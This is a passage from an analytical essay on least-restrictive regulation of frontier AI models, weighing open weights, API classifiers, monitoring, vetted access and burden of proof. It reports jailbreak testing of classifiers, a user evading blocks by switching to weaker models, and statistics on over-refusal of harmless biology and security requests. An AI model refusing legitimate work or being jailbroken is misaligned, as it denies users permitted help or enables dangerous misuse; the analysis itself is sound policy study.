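The second condition is easy to overlook because a developer can publish one version of a model and host another. In a hypothetical example, suppose a model is strong in both biology and hacking, the tolerance is 5 for each, and the total risk is the sum of the two versions' risks.

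| Option | Biology risk | Hacking risk | Within 5 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full weights | 12 | 4 | No |
| Publish weights trained without hazardous biology | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Host the full model and publish nothing | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Publish the filtered weights and host the full model | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The last option gives users everything the two before it do, so it's the least restrictive one that passes. An order to keep all the weights private would be more restrictive than necessary. But if the hacking risk of any published version were 8 instead of 4, every option that includes publication would fail, and the developer would have to host the model without publishing any version. Filtering out hacking knowledge might lower that risk, but it could also make the model useless to defenders.

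Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use capability, for trusted users, and one without it. Amodei calls research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules a promising way to make open weights safer. If such methods work in frontier models, regulators will less often be able to justify withholding every version of the weights.

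The fourth condition may not hold for long, because open models may trail closed ones by only a few months. An order to withhold weights should therefore lapse, or at least come up for review, when a real substitute appears.

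## Can API safeguards meet the tolerance without shutting users out?

API safeguards now stop most of the attacks that testers try, and most users rarely notice them. They work less well for biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate requests closely resemble dangerous ones. Developers can offer these users a separate tier with looser safeguards, but they have to apply first. It's harder to tell whether these measures meet a risk tolerance, because the published figures are mostly counts of blocked requests, not measures of the harm that gets through.

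### What each safeguard does

Developers first train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, which mainly stops people who ask openly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the company's safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. Refusals also burden people whose harmless questions sound alarming, such as a crime novelist asking about poisons.

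Classifiers are a second check, separate from the model. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. They reduce the risk from people who get past the model's refusals, and most of the burden falls on specialists in the subjects they cover.

Developers also monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations and ban users who break the rules. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Monitoring can catch misuse that isn't apparent from any single request, though often only after the user has had some help. It also reduces the privacy of users who follow the rules. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) sets a 30-day retention period for all traffic to the two models, including that of business customers.

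A ban does little if the user can quickly open a new account, so a developer may also check identities. Identity checks deter casual misuse more than misuse by states, and they exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are.

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model could train away its refusals. To prevent this, the developer can screen their training data, test the resulting model or not offer fine-tuning at all. These measures burden researchers and companies that need to adapt the model to sensitive work, such as studying toxins.

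Finally, developers can relax some of these safeguards for vetted users. This limits who gets the dangerous functions without removing them for everyone, but it shuts out anyone who fails the vetting, can't wait for it or never knew to apply.

### How much they block

The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's "constitutional" classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules that allow, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the improved first generation with its successor.

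| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The second generation works in two stages. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a closer look rather than a refusal.

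Anthropic measured attacks on the two generations of classifiers differently, but it reports that the second has the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested. If so, the newer classifier protects better, refuses fewer harmless requests and costs less to run. Under a least-restrictive-measure requirement, a developer able to use it could not justify keeping the older one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack in over 1,700 hours of testing obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that obtained seven such answers would not have met that standard, although seven might be enough for an attacker. On the other hand, some attacks cut the model's score on a PhD-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may be left with a much less useful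 model. Anthropic warns that people could probably find attacks that weaken the model less.

Anthropic also had outsiders test Fable 5. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, a method that lets the user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. One outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. This is worrying because determined attackers have more time than the institute did.

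According to OpenAI figures reported in Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Astra avec de nouveaux garde-fous contre les usages malveillants*, Astra itself refuses 91.5% of malicious requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve therefore gets past this first layer. OpenAI adds classifiers that follow suspicious accounts across several conversations, and a system that can cut off unauthorised behaviour in real time.

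If a second layer caught 95% of malicious requests and failed independently of the first, about 0.4% would get through both. The true figure is probably higher, because a request that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the other.

To estimate residual risk from these percentages, a regulator would need to know both how many malicious requests people make and how often a successful one leads to harm. The percentages can also go out of date suddenly. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, which could change the results of a test run with the classifiers on.

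### A 1% error rate

Suppose a million people each send a model ten requests a day, and one request in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests per day | Total | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

The classifier blocks about 1,050 harmless requests for every harmful one. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier detects and f its wrongful refusal rate, the number of harmless requests blocked per harmful one is

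f(1 − h) / (d × h).

When h is tiny, this number is large even for a good classifier. At a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%, the developer would still block about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Wrongful refusals fall mainly on requests that resemble bioweapons research. If they were spread at random, about 96,000 of the million users would meet at least one each day, and 95% would within a month. Most would rephrase the question and carry on. Suppose instead that all the wrongful refusals fall on professional biologists, who make one request in 1,000. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean refusing half of their requests.

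A regulator applying the restraint duty would therefore need refusal rates for each affected group. Under the protection duty, it would compare the five harmful requests that got through each day with the tolerance. If five is within the tolerance, the developer could look for a classifier that refuses fewer biologists and still misses no more than five harmful requests a day.

### Fable 5's biology block

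Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it expected this to frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic.

A blocked request goes to a weaker Opus model, and the user is told about the switch. This is less restrictive than a refusal because a patient asking about a blood test still gets an answer. The fallback can also limit the risk a new model adds. Anthropic found that with the cyber classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8, which customers already had, so the release added little hacking risk as long as the classifiers held.

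The alternative to the block was to hold back the whole model until the biology classifier improved, which Anthropic estimates would have taken weeks or months. Biologists would have waited for Fable 5's help either way, but the block let everyone else use the model sooner, so it was clearly less restrictive than a delay.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model instead of Fable 5 by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the added access also raised the risk a little.

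Professional biologists gained much less than patients and students, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on hacking for the later Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses. This doesn't necessarily breach the restraint duty, because a developer that is uncertain about the residual risk may need some margin to be confident of staying within the tolerance. But the developer should narrow the margin as its evidence improves.

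### Who gets the full model

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted users, before paying ChatGPT subscribers. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of alpha testers and then for Daybreak Blue, an extension of the programme. It deliberately added friction for the public that can slow legitimate work. In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set, and directs security teams to apply through Daybreak.

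OpenAI restricted Astra after it crossed the company's "Critical" capability threshold for hacking, but that threshold doesn't set a tolerance for risk. Neither do the published refusal rates, which only compare Astra with its predecessor. To judge whether OpenAI gave too few testers access, a court would need to compare the risk under that arrangement with the risk if, say, every verified security company could use the same functions.

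Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has all the safeguards, while Mythos 5 lifts some of them for vetted users. Anthropic gives cyber defenders the hacking functions. For biologists, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Separating access by field is better than a single tier that unlocks everything, because a vaccine researcher gets what she needs without also getting the hacking functions. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards on several models.

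Anthropic comes a little closer to stating a tolerance. It wants any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop the attack before anyone uses the jailbreak at scale. Testers could check part of this by measuring how long an attack takes and how soon the company notices. But this standard doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable, and in biology a single use could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

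Anthropic also considered its earlier, lighter practice of blocking only a narrow set of bioweapons questions, but was "no longer certain" that this was enough. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards fell short of its threshold for novel weapons but could still significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgment is a reason to doubt the narrow block, but it is not an estimate of the risk that would remain. Such doubt might be enough to defend the broad block if the challenger bore the burden of proof, as under Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement. If the burden were on the developer, the developer would need to show more.

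Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A limited first release doesn't set a tolerance. It's easiest to justify when the developer uses the time to test the model and states which result would end the restriction. Otherwise users can't tell whether the restriction is a short precaution or permanent.

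### When safeguards blocked the investigators

Safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its July break-in. To have AI reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 records, the company's staff had to submit real attack commands, but the closed models they tried blocked them.

华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a model they can run on their own servers checked and ready before an attack.

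Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI said it had brought the company into its trusted access programme, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. By then, Hugging Face's staff had needed another model. A vetted tier therefore meets the restraint duty for defenders only if they can get access quickly. Developers could give provisional access to organisations under attack after confirming that they control the affected servers.

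CNA also quotes Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who argues that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, thinks companies should give different users different capabilities rather than simply remove the guardrails or apply one refusal policy to everyone.

The delay did limited damage because a capable open model happened to be available. If regulators had kept comparable weights private, the same classifiers would have left the investigators without a good tool. Regulators therefore can't assess API safeguards and limits on open weights separately, because a strict rule on one does more harm when the rule on the other is also strict.

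### What monitoring found

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives the strongest case for keeping some models on the developer's servers. It describes five cases of potential biological misuse by working scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* notes that Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm.

One investigation began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The company banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies. If the scientists had been using a downloaded model, its developer would have had no blocked request to investigate.

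In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help.

The other cases show how much the safeguards let through. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Two projects on toxins went ahead with little obstruction, because Anthropic had designed the relevant classifier to keep known weapons from novices, not to stop experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow beneficial research and prevent harmful research when the two look the same, and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

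Bans didn't always last either. The operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform was back within days. It's also unclear whether any of the bans prevented an attack. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. In the toxin cases, one of which was a project to develop painkillers, Anthropic banned the users for breaking its rules on supported regions, which doesn't require proof of danger.

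Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone found by such a search would mostly exclude harmless researchers. The bird flu case suggests a milder response, limiting the user to a weaker model while investigators find out more.

The only misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the report was one case of copying a model's abilities. Strong safeguards could explain this, but Fable 5 had been public only since June, Mythos had few users, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

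Monitoring can also make access less restrictive, because a developer that can spot misuse and withdraw access may be able to admit people it would otherwise have to exclude. To satisfy the protection duty, the developer has to notice the misuse before the user has learned enough to cause harm. That is plausible for a long research project with thousands of messages, but much less so when one answer is enough.

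## When is a less restrictive safeguard feasible, and who must prove it?

Many disputes under a least-restrictive-measure requirement would concern which safeguards are feasible. A regulator might order a developer to check its customers' identities, and the developer might reply that a classifier would be enough. If the classifier is expensive or untested, the outcome depends on how the statute defines feasibility and who must prove that the classifier works.

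### Four legal wordings

Under Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement, an alternative counts only if it is "reasonably available taking into account technical and economic feasibility". Feasibility includes the costs of running and complying with the alternative, and the resources of the state that would have to adopt it. Prévost explains that a developing country needn't switch to a milder measure if it lacks the money or technical capacity. An inspection scheme could therefore be available to Australia but not to a poorer country, which could keep its import ban.

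British safety law requires employers to take precautions that are "reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) ignores an employer's size and finances when applying this test, so that all employers face the same standard.

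If C is the cost of a safeguard and B is the value of the harm it is expected to prevent, an employer may leave it out only if

C > k × B,

where k is greater than 1. HSE has no formula for k, but its guidance gives rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Suppose a classifier costs £6 million a year and prevents £1 million of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, and so would a factor of 2. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to use it.

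The gross-disproportion test has critics. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that HSE applies *Edwards* to criminal duties, although the case was a personal-injury claim that predates the modern safety statute. SHP also reports that Lord Mance later criticised the test in *Baker*.

A bigger problem with copying the *Edwards* test for AI is that it counts only risk reduction as a benefit. An open API with a classifier lets more people use a model than vetting does, but the test doesn't count that wider access. HSE tells employers to choose the option with the lowest residual risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. A legislature that wanted a restraint duty would have to compare a safeguard's cost with both the risk it removes and the access it preserves.

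In Britain, a duty to take "practicable" precautions is stricter than a duty to take "reasonably practicable" ones. A blog summary, *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd* (2010), describes a 1953 case about dust in a steel foundry. The employer installed an extractor as soon as someone thought of it, and the Court of Appeal did not hold the employer liable for not installing it earlier. A precaution is "practicable" only if experts know about it and the industry can apply it. Once it is practicable, the employer must adopt it whatever the expense.

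The EU's AI Act refers to the "state of the art", a standard set by what a developer's field can currently do. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, treats this standard as part of the duty to reduce the risks of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to an acceptable level. A developer's lack of money doesn't lower the standard. The standard rises as techniques improve, so a safeguard that was good enough last year might not be now.

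The term "technically feasible" often appears alongside other conditions, so whether engineers can do something may not be the only test. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content* explains that the EU's code of practice on marking requires the techniques to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act also requires providers to take implementation costs into account, so cost may be relevant despite the word "technically".

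The code's drafters made forensic detection optional because the technique wasn't mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. This gives some indication of how regulators treat immature techniques.

| Wording | Does cost count? | Whose resources matter? | Does an unproven technique qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
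| "Reasonably available taking into account technical and economic feasibility" | Yes | Those of the state that would adopt it | Only if the challenger can show that it would meet the tolerance |
| "Reasonably practicable" | Yes, but only a grossly disproportionate cost is an excuse | The duty-holder's finances don't count | Sometimes, if it is cheap and likely to help |
| "State of the art" | Not by itself | The measure is what the field can do | Probably not until experts accept it |
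| "Technically feasible" | Not by itself, though the statute may add it | Nobody's in particular | Unclear unless the statute sets a standard of maturity |

### Feasible safeguards or a feasible tolerance?

A feasibility qualifier can apply either to the list of safeguards or to the tolerance, and the two readings lead to opposite results. Suppose the developer in the first section's example can't afford a classifier or vetting. An open API without a classifier would leave a risk of 7, which exceeds the tolerance of 5.

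If the qualifier applies to the safeguards, the classifier and vetting are excluded. The remaining forms of access exceed the tolerance, so the developer has to withhold the model from users. If the qualifier applies to the tolerance, the developer has to reduce the risk toward 5 only as far as is feasible. It can then open the API and leave the public with a risk of 7, which is less protection than the public was promised.

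Anyone who adopts the second reading must explain why withholding the model isn't itself a feasible safeguard. For physical plants, HSE's explanation is that if the "very essence or ethos" of a business depends on a particular design, HSE can't stop the business by rejecting that design. It can only ask how to make the design as safe as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a company founded to publish open models could argue that publishing weights is the essence of its business. If this argument were valid under an AI law, the law would exempt the releases that are hardest to undo.

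Teichmann takes the stricter view that a provider shouldn't deploy a high-risk AI system if state-of-the-art measures can't reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level. On this view, the acceptable level of risk stays fixed, and some models will stay private as a result.

Developers may also want an excuse based on their competitors' conduct. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports on a July meeting about clauses that would let a company deploy a riskier model if competitors had already deployed unsafe ones. The EU's AI Office accepted such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards on evidence and procedure. A statute that allowed this excuse would need to state it explicitly, because competitors' conduct is irrelevant to whether a safeguard is feasible.

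The drafter therefore has to decide what happens if no feasible safeguard meets the tolerance. Before release, the default can be to withhold the model. For a hosted model already in use, the developer can withdraw it or switch off the dangerous functions. Once the weights are public, the law can only require the developer and hosting sites to reduce the risk as far as they can.

For less serious risks, a statute can give developers time to comply instead of an exemption. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that providers of AI systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output, while newer systems had to comply from their first day. A grace period makes sense for labels on chatbot text, but much less for a model that can help people build weapons, since the harm might happen before the period ends.

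### A watermark that users can't remove

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic began doing so in August 2026. The company can do this because it runs the model on its own servers. When a model's weights are open, users can switch off a separate watermarking program, and they might be able to train away a watermark built into the model.

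No marking technique is perfect, even for hosted models. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* explains that no single method currently meets all of the AI Act's requirements, so the code asks for at least two layers of marking where necessary. One layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (fragments of words) needs no watermark, according to Freshfields. The code's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), asked for advice on feasible ways to mark software code.

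Suppose a regulator wants watermarks that users can't remove, and no developer can make them for a model with open weights. If feasibility only limits which safeguards the regulator can choose from, the developer has to keep the weights private. If it also raises the level of risk the regulator must accept, the developer can publish the weights with a watermark that some users will remove. Publishing seems better for a model that writes ordinary text, because keeping the weights private would deprive users of a lot to prevent some unlabeled text. It would be harder to defend for a model that makes convincing videos of real people.

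### Identity checks by a small developer

Suppose a company with 2,000 customers would have to spend $200,000 a year on identity checks. Under a test like the one in trade law, it could argue that the checks aren't reasonably available to a company of its size. Under the British test, its finances wouldn't matter, and the regulator would compare the $200,000 with the harm the checks would prevent.

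The number of customers could still matter indirectly. If misuse grows with the number of users, checking 2,000 customers prevents less harm than checking 2 million. But if a single customer could cause a catastrophe, a small customer base isn't very reassuring.

Removing identity checks from the list might not help the small company. If an anonymous API exceeds the tolerance, the company could serve only a few partners it already knows, while a larger competitor with the same model could serve every customer it verified. The small company might do better selling access through a cloud platform that already checks its users. A statute should therefore count a safeguard as available if the developer can buy it from someone else.

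### Tamper resistance shown only on small models

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has made small models harder to misuse, but nobody has shown that it works as well on models near the frontier. Whether the law requires developers to use filtering is a separate question from whether they may rely on it.

A cheap technique may be worth requiring before anyone has proved that it works. In the experiments described earlier, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. For a model that costs $300 million to train, filtering might cost up to $3 million. If the British test applied a factor of 10, the developer could refuse only if filtering would prevent less than $300,000 of expected harm, though it would also count the value of the useful training data lost. Under the *Adsett* test, the developer could reply that the industry doesn't yet know how to apply the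 technique at this scale.

The developer couldn't use the same uncertain evidence to show that its open weights meet the tolerance. A user group that proposed filtered weights as a less restrictive alternative to an API would have the same difficulty, because it would have to show how well filtering works in a model of that size.

Better evidence would change the answer for later models. HSE expects employers to adopt a higher standard when new technology makes it reasonably practicable, but accepts that older plants may keep higher risks because safety equipment is harder to add afterwards. Similarly, adding a data filter to a finished model can mean retraining it. That might excuse the developer from filtering an old model, but if the developer hasn't published the weights yet, it should still have to meet the tolerance.

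### Who has to prove it

Under section 40 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an accused employer must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. In February 1975, an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He reasoned that employers would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975).

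This argument is fairly strong for AI developers too, because they know what their safeguards cost and how often attacks get through, and they can test alternatives before release. But a small developer may have to withhold a harmless model because it can't afford the tests.

Placing the burden on the regulator avoids this. But the regulator then needs evidence that only the developer might have, and it will often lose when a model is new and has had little testing. The American asbestos case shows how heavy the burden can become if the regulator has to rule out every milder measure.

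In trade law, the country that proposes a milder alternative bears the burden of proof. Under Article 5.8 of the treaty, in the text reprinted by FAO, that country can ask the importing state to explain a measure that isn't based on an international standard and may restrict its exports. Prévost points out that the explanation can help it build a case.

A separate rule, Article 4.1, applies when an exporting country wants an importing state to accept a different safeguard. The exporting country must show that its safeguard meets the importing state's tolerance and give that state reasonable access for inspection and testing. The EU's marking code takes a similar approach. According to National Law Review, a company that signs the code can use a different technique if it proves to the authorities that the technique works equally well. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of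 Practice, Explained* that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and may face more scrutiny.

These rules work when the party with the burden of proof can get the evidence. A developer can compare its classifier with an identity check, but a patients' group that wants access to a biology model usually can't, because it has neither the model's weights nor the records of blocked requests. If the law makes such a group prove that a less restrictive safeguard is feasible, it should also require the developer to let independent testers try that safeguard.

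### When the evidence fits both answers

In the invented example about ranking restrictions, the tolerated yearly risk of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, and the open API's risk was 0.6 in 1,000. If the evidence supports only a range of 0.2 to 3 in 1,000, the API's risk could be above or below the tolerance, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

| Who has the burden | What they must prove | What happens |
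|---|---|---|
| The regulator | The open API's risk is above 1 | The regulator fails, because the risk could be 0.2, and the API stays open |
| The developer | The open API's risk is 1 or less | The developer fails, because the risk could be 3, and only vetted options remain |
| Users who propose the open API instead of vetting | The open API's risk is 1 or less | The users fail, and vetting stays in place |

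The standard of proof also matters. If a court requires certainty, the party with the burden of proof loses. If the claim only has to be more likely true than not, the result depends on how likely each value in the range is.

If every value from 0.2 to 3 is equally likely, the chance that the risk is within the tolerance of 1 is 0.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 29%, so the developer loses. If instead each doubling is equally likely, so that a risk between 0.2 and 0.4 is as likely as one between 1 and 2, that chance is about 59%, and the developer wins. But the average risk under this second assumption is about 1.03 in 1,000, so the developer would lose if the statute applied the tolerance to the average.

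Experts could reasonably disagree about which assumption is right, so a regulator should say in advance how it will treat uncertain estimates. Otherwise, each side will pick the method that favours it. HSE expects companies to vary the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis, particularly when they use it to argue that further safety measures aren't reasonably practicable. Developers could also vary the assumptions in their risk estimates.

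### Restricting first and testing afterwards

While the range is so wide, the regulator could impose a provisional restriction, like those that Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows, and look for the missing evidence. In a dispute that Prévost describes, Japan required exporters to test a quarantine treatment separately on each variety of fruit. It couldn't rely on Article 5.7 because the information it had collected didn't address whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties. Similarly, an AI regulator that limited an API to vetted users would have to find out whether opening it would exceed the tolerance, and more research on the model's general abilities wouldn't be enough.

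The treaty sets no fixed deadline for reviewing a provisional measure. What counts as a reasonable time depends partly on how hard it is to get the missing information. That protects states when the research is slow, but it could let an AI regulator prolong a restriction until the model is obsolete. *Provisional measures under Article 5.7* (Lang, 2008) examines the related problem of a state that takes a legitimate provisional measure and then refuses to do the required research. A fixed expiry date would at least make an AI regulator justify continuing the restriction.

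### The value of waiting

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer may do better to host a model first and publish it later.

Suppose publishing a model would give users 1 unit of benefit a month more than an API does, for 24 months. There is a 10% chance that the published model is dangerous, in which case it would cause harm H. A three-month test would reveal the danger. If the developer publishes now, the expected value is

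24 − 0.1H.

If it waits and publishes only if the model is safe, the expected value is

0.9 × 21 = 18.9.

Waiting is better if the possible harm, H, is greater than 51. If H is 200, publishing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 18.9. If H is 30, publishing now is worth 21, so the delay loses more value than it saves.

This depends on the test reducing the developer's uncertainty. If the result is as uncertain after three months as before, and the developer publishes anyway, users have lost 3 units without any benefit.

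Delay can itself cause irreversible harm. For Hugging Face's investigators, access to a capable model three months later would have been useless. A regulator that delays the release of a model's weights should therefore consider interim access for people with urgent needs, such as a hosted version for security teams. If the risk from that access would stay within the tolerance, refusing it would make the temporary restriction more restrictive than necessary.

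### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, proposes that a government could block a release if milder safeguards couldn't act in time, but only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would reduce the danger. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, so ordinary fraud and faulty products wouldn't count. The test also covers closed models, because a government could stop a company from offering access to one. As of July 2026, Buytaert hadn't seen public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

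Buytaert prefers that most AI regulation work like road safety regulation. Governments set standards for cars, license drivers and can punish bars that serve drunk customers, so that each rule applies to someone who can prevent the harm.

Unlike the full requirement, Buytaert's proposal would allow publication by default when the evidence is weak, because it puts the burden of proof on the government. In the example with a risk between 0.2 and 3, the government would probably lack clear evidence, so it couldn't block the release. Buytaert acknowledges that publishing weights is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restricting them. But clear evidence might arrive only after people have downloaded the model. His test also has no numerical tolerance, so people could dispute what counts as "much easier".

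A short provisional power would address part of this problem. The government could delay publication while it looked for the evidence, then apply his test when the period ended. His default in favour of openness would still protect developers from a permanent ban based on speculation.

### A model clause

A legislature could combine these ideas by placing the burden of proof on the developer for weights and on the regulator for access that the developer can withdraw. This division is imperfect because a user may learn something dangerous before the developer closes the account. For biology, a legislature might put the burden on the developer in both cases. The clause below applies the restraint duty only to the regulator, and its time limits are illustrative.

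1. Before assessing a model, the regulator must publish the highest yearly risk of each kind of catastrophe that it will accept from a release, and how it will treat uncertain estimates.
2. A developer must keep the residual risk of its release within this tolerance. The cost or difficulty of a safeguard does not excuse it from this duty.
3. Before restricting access, the regulator must compare its proposal with every less restrictive option that the developer or an affected user supports with evidence. It must choose the least restrictive feasible option that meets the tolerance. If no form of access does, it may prohibit the release.
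4. An option is feasible if a competent developer could use it now, including by buying it from others, at a cost not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove or the access it would preserve. The developer's own finances do not count.
5. The developer must prove that publishing weights would meet the tolerance. For access that the developer can withdraw, the regulator must prove that the access would exceed it. The developer must give independent testers secure access to the model and its safeguards.
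6. If the evidence about withdrawable access is insufficient, the regulator may restrict that access for up to 90 days while it tests less restrictive options. It may extend the restriction once, for the same period, if the tests are under way.
7. Every other restriction expires after 12 months unless the regulator renews it on current evidence. Expiry does not release the developer from paragraph 2.
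8. The regulator must review a restriction within 30 days if a comparable model becomes available or a less restrictive safeguard proves effective. The developer or an affected user may ask a court to enforce this clause.

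## Can EU regulators impose the requirement?

EU law already contains two parts of a least-restrictive-measure requirement. EU institutions must choose the least restrictive measure that achieves their aim, so a court can annul an order that restricts access to a model more than necessary. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks. But neither the Act nor its code of practice appears to stop a developer from restricting a safe model.

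### Suitable, necessary and balanced

The limit on regulators comes from proportionality, a general principle that binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. Carlos Mougan and 21 co-authors, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, describe three steps in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*:

1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it contributes consistently to a legitimate aim.
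2. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.
3. It must be balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

The best-known statement of the second step comes from a dispute over hormones in livestock farming. In 1988 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned the use of five of them. Drug companies and their trade body, Fedesa, argued that the ban would create a black market, that information and advice would be enough to calm consumers, and that the companies' losses would be out of proportion to the benefits.

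In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called *Fedesa*, the European Court of Justice confirmed that authorities choosing between several appropriate measures must use the least onerous. But it rejected all three arguments against the hormone ban. Allowing only "natural" hormones might not have prevented a black market either, and would have required costly checks that might not work. Labels and information wouldn't have removed the trade barriers created by differing national rules. The court also thought the ban's aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders.

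A judgment from the same year about a levy on cereals, available from BAILII, uses "least restrictive" instead of "least onerous". Feshti and Golemi say that under this rule the Commission should choose the least restrictive of several equally suitable measures.

### When is a milder measure "equally effective"?

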